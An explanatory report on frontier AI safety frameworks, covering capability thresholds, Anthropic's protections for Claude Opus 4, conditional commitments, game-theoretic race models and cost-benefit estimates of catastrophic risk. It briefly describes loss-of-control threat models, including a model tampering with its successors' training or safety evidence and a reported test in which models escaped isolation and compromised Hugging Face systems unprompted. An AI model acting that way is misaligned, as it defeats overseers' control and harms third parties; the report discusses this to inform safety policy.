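# The feasibility and industry-wide adoption of frontier AI safety standards

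## What the standards ask for and the two questions about them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are all examples, and each has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities require which protective measures. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of these frameworks, counted twelve that had been published.

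The frameworks cover a narrow set of very bad outcomes, and companies handle lesser harms under other policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, puts the economic figure at tens of billions and acknowledges that developers share no standard definition of such harm.

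Four dangers account for most of the concern. One is mass-casualty weapons, since a model might supply the biological or chemical expertise that an attacker lacks. Another, already current, is cyberattack on a scale that human hackers could not manage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the company's highest cybersecurity threshold for the first time, having concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with little human guidance.

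Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people who run it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places most of the near-term risk inside AI companies, where a model with wide access could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports a milder case from internal security tests, in which models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to, compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The remaining danger is runaway automation of AI research, in which models improve their successors faster than anyone can check the results. One of OpenAI's markers for this is that models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several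 months.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of severe harm from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check inputs and outputs. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Security controls protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without filters, so theft defeats most other safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, grades this protection by security level, from SL1, which keeps out amateurs, to SL5, which should keep out the most capable states. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, so they cannot enforce safeguards afterwards.

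Developers use isolation, testing and monitoring to guard against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups the company's measures by stage: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once its own staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the model is released.

### How a safety framework works

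Most frameworks have an if-then structure. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer has defined in advance, the developer must strengthen its safeguards before going further. A separate judgement follows about whether the risk that remains with those safeguards running is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum values this structure because companies don't have to invest early in protection against abilities that no model has, and they have a fixed point at which to start.

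The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows the steps in order. A model would cross the relevant threshold if it gave people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (OpenAI has a close equivalent for "novice" actors, and measures the help against the tools available in 2021.) Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had fallen well short of the threshold but had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic then decided to build the stronger protections for its next top model, before knowing whether that model would need them.

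In tests, Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and its answers to experts who probed it were more worrying. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. These results did not prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But as Anthropic explained at the time, a model gets the higher protections unless the company has determined that it is sufficiently far below the threshold, and the company could not determine that for Opus 4.

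Anthropic designed the filters on the view that making such a weapon takes a long time and often fails, and that most of the help a model could give would come through repeated exchanges. The main concern is therefore a "universal" jailbreak, which reliably gets past the model's safeguards for the length of a project, rather than a single leaked fact. To make these jailbreaks harder to find, Anthropic wrote out which uses it would prohibit, which it would plainly permit and which lay in between, generated artificial examples of each, and trained separate language models on them to screen conversations in real time. At launch, the filters covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also had slower checks on past conversations, rewards for outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and a procedure for retraining the filters within days or weeks of a discovery. Vetted organisations with a legitimate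 need could get exemptions.

The company added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. Another control caps the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, the cap gives defenders time to notice a theft. The standard covered attacks by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not by states that target the company specifically or by sophisticated insiders.

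Anthropic then released Opus 4 with the protections in place. It had determined that the model did not need the next tier up. It kept testing and reserved the right to relax the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

In such cases, the company that earns money from a release also decides whether it is safe enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision, but the board and a separate trust must also approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

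Sometimes a model reaches a capability threshold before the required safeguards exist. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two tiers, High and Critical, and for Critical capabilities the company wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. An if-then rule that requires a company to stop development is much harder to keep than one that requires it to add a filter, especially since competitors may not stop.

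### Promises, standards and laws

A unilateral commitment is a developer's promise that applies regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic describes its policy before February 2026 this way, although that policy let the company reconsider if a rival pressed ahead without equivalent measures. A conditional commitment applies only if competitors meet a stated condition. For example, under Anthropic's current policy, if there is strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay its work until it does.

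Standards can also include conditions that loosen a company's duties. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if another company has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI must first confirm that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, must announce the change, and must stay more protective than the other company. Google says more generally that whether it adopts its protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

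All these clauses stem from a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted but each does better by not acting. A developer that pauses to build safeguards bears the whole burden of the pause, and the danger to the public may hardly fall if others carry on. The same problem leads companies to argue about marginal risk, the risk one developer adds given the risk that others' systems already pose. A dangerous model may add almost no marginal risk if rivals have released similar ones, though it would still count as dangerous when measured against a fixed year. The Forum sees problems with both methods, because a fixed baseline can put a careful company at a disadvantage and marginal reasoning can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, compound into a large one.

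A framework that a company writes for itself is a voluntary promise, and the company can change it. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra neared the Critical cybersecurity threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An industry standard is a common rule that several companies accept. The industry may also set up a self-regulatory body to write and check rules for its own members, so that a company that breaks the standard answers to its peers. Joint pledges fall somewhere between the two. Six companies signed one at the White House in September 2026, which a headline described as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

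A law lets the state enforce a rule, but it need not dictate the rule's content. California's Senate Bill 53, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds, but the quoted passage does not set their level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a little more specific. Its signatories commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

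### The two questions

People disagree about whether planning and investment can make the necessary safeguards achievable, and about whether a company that adopts them should press its competitors to do the same. The answer to each question affects the other. A company can adopt a cheap safeguard alone with little concern for what its rivals do, but an expensive one is easier to afford under a shared standard, because paying for it doesn't put any company at a competitive disadvantage.

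"Feasible" can mean that a safeguard is technically possible, which is still an open question in the hardest cases. Anthropic's policy includes "moonshot" research into protecting model weights from the world's best-resourced attackers, and that label suggests the company does not yet know how to do it.

It can also mean that a single company can bear the safeguard's safety cost, which is the money, computing power, time or usefulness that the safeguard takes away. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. In its 2025 security standard, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security, and the figure was 5.2 percent when it released Opus 4. Filters also block some legitimate questions from biologists and doctors, a loss that is hard to quantify. How much a company can bear depends partly on what its rivals spend, so a company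 may be unable to sustain a safeguard alone but manage it comfortably if its rivals must adopt it too.

Feasibility can also mean that a safeguard will be ready in time. A safeguard that starts working a year after the dangerous capability appears has failed at its main job, even if it is well engineered. Anthropic's cap on outgoing data is a small example. In May 2025 the company called the cap preliminary and expected the limits to eventually become tight enough to make undetected theft very difficult, but gave no date. Planning and early investment most directly affect readiness. They can also lower costs, but they may do little for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

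A company can pursue adoption in four ways. The first is to set an example. Anthropic (2026) says its policy has aimed from the start to offer a framework that others might draw on when writing their own. Under this approach the company bears the cost of the safeguards, and it influences only companies inclined to copy it. The second is to persuade its peers directly, through industry groups, shared research or private argument. This costs less but does not change their commercial incentives.

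A company that makes its own conduct depend on its rivals' conduct changes their incentives a little, since a careful rival then knows that its care will not simply hand the lead to someone else. This requires information that the company may not have, and Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell whether the conditions in its own policy hold. Finally, a company can ask for legislation, as OpenAI did when it urged governments to enact safety and security requirements for developers. A law also binds companies that are unwilling to act voluntarily, but it takes time to pass and applies in only one country unless others adopt something similar.

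Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, but none settles both. Formal models of competition show which assumptions lead rivals to cut corners, but not whether real companies fit those assumptions. Cost-benefit arguments show what someone has to believe about the risks for building frontier AI to be worthwhile. Measurements of filters and monitoring show how much of a burden they add for a particular model at a particular date. The history of one company's policy can show what happens to a promise under commercial pressure, but a single case can't separate the effect of that pressure from an honest change of mind. Comparisons across companies can establish that their frameworks are similar, but are much weaker evidence of who influenced whom. Audits compare what companies promised with what outsiders can see they did. Other industries have decades of experience with self-regulation,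 though their hazards and customers differ from those of AI. Joint pledges and new laws bear most directly on whether all the leading developers can bind themselves at once, but they have had the least time to succeed or fail.

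## What models of competition predict about safety

Economists and political scientists have built formal models to study the worry that careful companies lose ground to careless ones. In these models, a few hypothetical developers each choose how much to invest in safety, knowing that the others face the same choice. Researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. The models can show what would have to change for competition to stop eroding safety, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is.

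### A race for a single prize

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

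A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Safety can move a team's score by at most one point, so skill usually decides the race when μ is large, and cutting corners usually decides it when μ is small.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the range of possible capability. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But lowering safety also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n with n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ and e both at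 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five, because a team with more rivals is less likely to win by being careful and so loses less by taking risks. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero.

Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk when no team knows any capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when every team knows all of them. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

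Higher enmity never lowers the risk in this model, but the other results depend on the parameter values. When teams know only their own capability and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent if μ is 1, but lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 percent if μ is 6. At that higher value, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors. When enmity and μ are both low, the risk is lower if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

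The results also depend on the assumption that the highest score wins for certain. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced it with odds that shift gradually with the size of the lead. Public knowledge of capabilities then made races safer than private knowledge did, unless small leads were close to decisive, because competitors who see a wide gap between them compete less hard. The paper also counts the loser's precautions, since more than one competitor may test and use a dangerous technology. This fits frontier AI better, as every leading company releases models. It also makes the race more dangerous, because each competitor gives up speed for its own precautions but shares the benefit. If winner and loser count equally and enmity is 0.9, the safety level that uninformed competitors choose can fall by 45 percent.

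### Two companies and one standard

Competition can have the same effect without a finish line. Imagine two companies deciding whether to adopt a safety standard, with invented numbers. Adopting has a safety cost of c. A company that skips the standard while its rival adopts it takes business worth V from that rival. Each company that skips also imposes expected harm of D on both, for instance through an accident that brings lawsuits and harsh regulation on the whole industry. With c = 2, V = 3 and D = 4, one company's results look like this:

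| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts | −2 | −9 |
| Company skips | −1 | −8 |

Each company does better by 1 if it skips the standard, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip and lose 8 each, though they would lose only 2 each if both adopted. A company gains by adopting alone if D > c + V, meaning that the harm it avoids exceeds the cost of the standard plus the business it loses. Here D is 4 and c + V is 5, so it doesn't gain. Both adopting is better than both skipping whenever 2D > c, which is much easier to satisfy. The collective action problem arises when both companies would gain by adopting together but neither would gain by adopting alone.

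If c falls to 0.5, each company does better by adopting whatever its rival does. If the rival adopts, adopting gives −0.5 and skipping gives −1. If the rival skips, adopting gives −7.5 and skipping gives −8. Both companies therefore adopt without any agreement, as they would at any c below 1. This is the clearest case for investing in cheaper safeguards before asking rivals to use them. Liability law could have the same effect by raising D above 5. But D covers only harm to the companies themselves. It excludes public deaths that don't lead to lawsuits, lost sales or remorse for the companies, so both may skip a standard that society badly needs.

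Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked with a general version of this game while all three were at OpenAI. They named five factors that favour cooperation:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the other is likely to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** cooperation by both is worth a lot. A cheaper standard helps here.
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much. In the table it loses 9.
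- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival.
- **Shared downside:** carelessness by both hurts both badly.

Trust alone isn't enough in the two-company example, because a company that is certain its rival will adopt still does better by skipping. Askell and colleagues point out that trust and incentives reinforce each other, so a company that becomes more open about its intentions can start a virtuous cycle. That seems right if the rival already wants to reciprocate, but a rival that would rather exploit a careful competitor will mostly learn from a good example that it has the opportunity.

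### Conditional promises and verification

Suppose instead that each company commits to adopting the standard as long as the other does. A company that cheats without being noticed gets −1. If the rival notices, it drops the standard too, and the cheat gets −8. If q is the chance that cheating goes unnoticed, cheating gives −8 + 7q on average. Keeping the promise gives −2, so it is the better choice only while q is below 6/7. If V rises to 6, unnoticed cheating gives +2 and the limit on q falls to 0.6. In general, the limit is (2D − c)/(V + D).

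A limit of 6/7 is lenient, since catching one cheat in six would be enough. The limit tightens as the prize for cheating grows or the standard gets more expensive. With V back at 3 and c at 5, q must stay below 3/7. An expensive standard therefore needs better verification than a cheap one. If inspectors also mistakenly accuse an honest company with probability f, and its rival responds by dropping the standard, the promise holds only while q + f is below 6/7.

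The example treats detection as immediate, but companies keep their strongest models private for a while. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied the effect of this delay in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, and a safety threshold rises at a steady rate below their top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

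The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. If the rival instead responds to restraint with restraint, slowing down leads to lasting safety.

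Fudenberg and Koh then modelled firms whose new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release. In the middle range of risk, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough, because a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out and responds. If the risk is high enough, restraint survives any delay. They suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research, such as METR, could shorten the delay. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Both firms can then race forever because neither has any sign that the other has stopped.

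These results seem to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge about rivals is dangerous, largely because the teams in their model choose only once. A team can then use what it learns about a rival only to decide how hard to compete. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to respond when a rival breaks a promise. For a standard about safeguards, auditors could report whether a company complies without revealing how close it is to the lead. They couldn't do this for a promise about speed, because they would have to check the company's progress.

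Secrecy also carries risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time the United States learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Under a conditional promise, a company that catches its rival skipping the standard skips it too, so the public faces two sources of harm. A penalty that falls only on the cheat avoids this. In the example, if half of all cheating goes undetected, a fine of just over 2 each time cheating is detected is enough to keep both companies following the standard.

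*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties of this kind. It models a population of developers who tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Unsafe development is faster and costs less, but it carries a chance of a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. Developers meet in pairs and may promise each other to develop safely. If a developer breaks its promise, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down, and a partner that does so loses some speed too. A developer that refuses to promise escapes punishment, but partners who wanted an agreement then develop unsafely too.

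The modelled outcome depends on how risky unsafe development is. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, developers as a group do better by taking the risk when the chance of disaster is below about 33 percent, and they choose safety without intervention when it is above about 78 percent. Between these thresholds, they would all benefit from safety but tend to abandon it. Promises backed by sanctions made development much safer in this middle range, especially where punishment alone had worked badly. They also left developers free to take risks in the low range, where punishing every unsafe developer had suppressed too much innovation. But when punishing a developer for breaking its promise slowed both parties equally, some developers promised safety and then developed unsafely.

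The 33 percent figure shows how far this model is from describing catastrophic risk. In the model, a disaster destroys only the risk-taker's own winnings, so Han and colleagues count a one-in-four chance of disaster as acceptable. If a disaster could start a pandemic, the range in which society should leave developers alone would be tiny. Their case for letting companies refuse to sign is therefore weak for the harms that safety frameworks address. Their finding that signatories need an effective way to punish cheats applies to any industry pledge, because it doesn't depend on the disaster hurting only the risk-taker.

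### What one company's restraint achieves

Some recent models concern the speed of development more than particular safeguards. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race among three companies. The race begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and finishing early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

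In one model, racing companies spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the share of computing power to 0.06 percent, extend the time to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. A milder rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would lower that chance to 47 percent.

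The gap is so wide because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, while keeping the whole benefit of arriving sooner. Each also hopes to take the prize from the others, which doesn't benefit the industry as a whole. A racing company will delay another month only if doing so removes 33 times as much hazard as the companies would require if they decided together. The chance of catastrophe rises with the number of competitors, from 53 percent with two companies to 81 percent with four.

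One company's restraint does much less than a common rule. In Gan's baseline model, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one company, and a large one makes them slow only part of the way. A voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't last, because each signatory would gain by speeding up again. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capability finding immediately, since none could then get ahead. But in practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

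These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set how sensitive the prize is to speed so that companies would choose the assumed amount of research. If the prize were half as sensitive, the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. Companies in the model also choose their pace only once, so they can't reward or punish each other along the way. This rules out the conditional restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found and probably makes voluntary cooperation look more hopeless than it is.

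### When safer technology invites more risk

In the two-company example, a cheaper safeguard solves the problem because a company can only adopt the standard or skip it. Real developers can also respond to better safeguards by building something more dangerous, which economists call risk compensation. For example, drivers with seatbelts may drive a little faster, though usually not enough to cancel the benefit.

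Competition can make the effect stronger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model in which a breakthrough makes AI systems safer at any given level of performance. Companies then push for more performance to beat their rivals, and may take as much risk as before. But if they are already so reckless that they have reached the limit of what they can build, they can't increase performance any further, so the whole improvement goes to safety. Small advances in safety may therefore do the least good among companies that are already fairly careful.

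Safety research can even raise total risk in some versions of the model, though Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it rests on restrictive assumptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rivalry between states, also finds that safer technology can increase risk. Once the technology is safe enough, however, every further improvement reduces risk.

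In Gan's model, companies race faster when safety research improves, which cancels part of the safety gain. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Requiring every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, up from 5 percent, still cut the chance of catastrophe to about 54 percent, even though the companies also put more into capability research.

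Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result. In their model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms that stay within the safety threshold can then advance almost as fast as firms that race. Nobody has measured which effect is larger among AI developers. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post, takes no position on how large risk compensation is. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising the more safety-conscious competitor doesn't reliably improve safety unless that competitor is much more careful than the others.

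If a standard requires only a particular filter or a certain level of spending, a company can comply and use the added safety to justify a riskier model. Limiting the risk that remains once the safeguards are running prevents this, but it is much harder for an auditor to measure that risk than to check whether a filter is switched on.

### How well the models fit the industry

Many of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as one between the United States and China, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may matter too. Its players also learn about safety at a fixed rate that they can't change by investing. More players would make conditional promises less likely to hold. If a company's promise depends on four rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to keep the standard, the chance that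 all four do is only about 66 percent. Anthropic's conditional promise has this weakness because it depends on every relevant rival.

Companies have more reason to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the two companies in the example face the same choice every year, and cheating once ends cooperation for good. The cheat gains 1 this year and loses 6 in every later year, so keeping the promise is the better choice for any company that gives each year more than a seventh of the weight of the year before. Askell and colleagues warn that single-round games make the prospects for cooperation look too bleak for this reason. They add that if AI advances so fast that one lead could settle the contest, companies are in something closer to a single-round game.

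Customers and reputation could also change the payoffs. If buyers paid a premium worth more than 1 to a company that adopts the standard, both companies in the example would adopt it. Askell and colleagues argue that markets in other industries reward safety, with help from liability law and regulation, and that this is probably why drug companies don't compete by cutting safety as far as they can. The reward is weaker in AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm would fall on other people. For example, a bank may well pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little commercial reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from using the model to make a virus.

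People also don't always behave like the calculating players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a race game and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which replays the game with language models, a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but a player's unsafe moves add to its chance of losing everything. The volunteers' behavior suggests that a company is most likely to drop a safety standard when it is losing, so a promise made while it leads doesn't show whether it would keep the standard after falling behind. But in the game, an unsafe move endangers only the player who makes it, and volunteers are a poor stand-in for a company with lawyers and a board.

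The most basic objection is that AI competition may not be a race. Askell and colleagues accept that arriving first may bring little advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. Competition may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line, although that can still reward speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium, and self-interest can favour the moratorium. A country that loses the race without a disaster gets a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is close to zero, neither country has much reason to accept a greater risk of disaster to win.

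Companies' beliefs about W may matter as much as its true size, because a company that expects the winner to take everything will race even if it is wrong. Askell and colleagues therefore list correcting false beliefs about AI development among their strategies for cooperation. They also caution that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help make that true.

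## Weighing the benefits and risks of building frontier AI

The models of competition describe companies that have already decided to build frontier AI. Some critics think a company that fears a catastrophe shouldn't build it at all, however good its safeguards are. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk the benefits could justify. Their answers range from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent, depending mostly on what they assume about medicine and about how much people value extra wealth.

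### The case for building with safeguards

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Timing matters a great deal for people who are already ill. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million preventable deaths.

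Amodei also argues that if careful companies don't build the technology, authoritarian powers may end up controlling it. And he thinks safety researchers need strong models to work on. In his view, a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the problems researchers need to solve, so he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the strongest models, but a weaker one for a safety-minded company to be in the lead, since its researchers could learn much the same from a model a few months behind.

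In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, which safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also thinks one company can lower the risk from others through what he calls a "race to the top". Rivals can copy its published safety methods, and they may have to match its practices to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that this strategy has a drawback, because a company has the most influence when it leads, and leading speeds up the whole field.

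Amodei is right that the risk isn't fixed, and an estimate of it means little unless it specifies the safeguards in place. But each company controls only its own share of the risk, and the risk depends partly on how fast companies choose to develop AI. Amodei now wants the industry to slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it believed it couldn't build AI safely.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

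The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, did treat the risk as fixed, to see how much of it the benefits could justify. Suppose that AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year, with a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and the annual risk is 1 percent, another year costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption and brings 10 percent. At a risk of 2 percent the cost is 12 percent, and society should stop immediately. The break-even risk is about 1.7 percent a year, well within the range of expert disagreement.

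Even if society is right to go ahead at first, it should eventually stop, because people value their lives more as they get richer. How soon depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with a parameter called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and the value of life, v, rises slowly. With a 1 percent annual risk, society should then use AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and at the same annual risk society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

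Jones also modelled a single risk that society takes once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The highest risk of extinction worth accepting is then:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
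| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable have little left to gain from it. Longer lives justify far more risk, because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding death. So unless people value extra wealth much more than economists usually assume, the argument for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on medical gains, and it holds only if those gains require the dangerous systems. If specialised AI could deliver most of the cures, the main reason left to build the more dangerous systems would be the extra wealth they bring.

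In this model, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same. If AI doubles lifespans, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations get the longer lives too. But the model assumes that society either adopts AI now or never has it. If people could wait a few decades and get the same medical advances at a lower risk, concern for future generations would favour waiting. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best for as long as the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to allow for other sources of economic growth, which also weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

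### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will build AI and can pay to make it safer. If s is the share of income that society spends on this, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes V about 180. With a 1 percent risk and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

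Jones's fuller model gives much higher figures. He assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years, of which safety spending could remove at most half, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, even though this lowers the risk only to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

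These results depend heavily on how much safety spending reduces the risk. In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In Jones's main case, for example, safety spending wouldn't be worthwhile if it could remove only a tenth of the risk. Nobody has good measurements of how much catastrophic risk a billion dollars removes, so the model provides stronger support for a large budget for effective safeguards than for any particular percentage.

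The calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. An argument based on the vast number of possible future people would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and they think a democratic government couldn't adopt such a policy.

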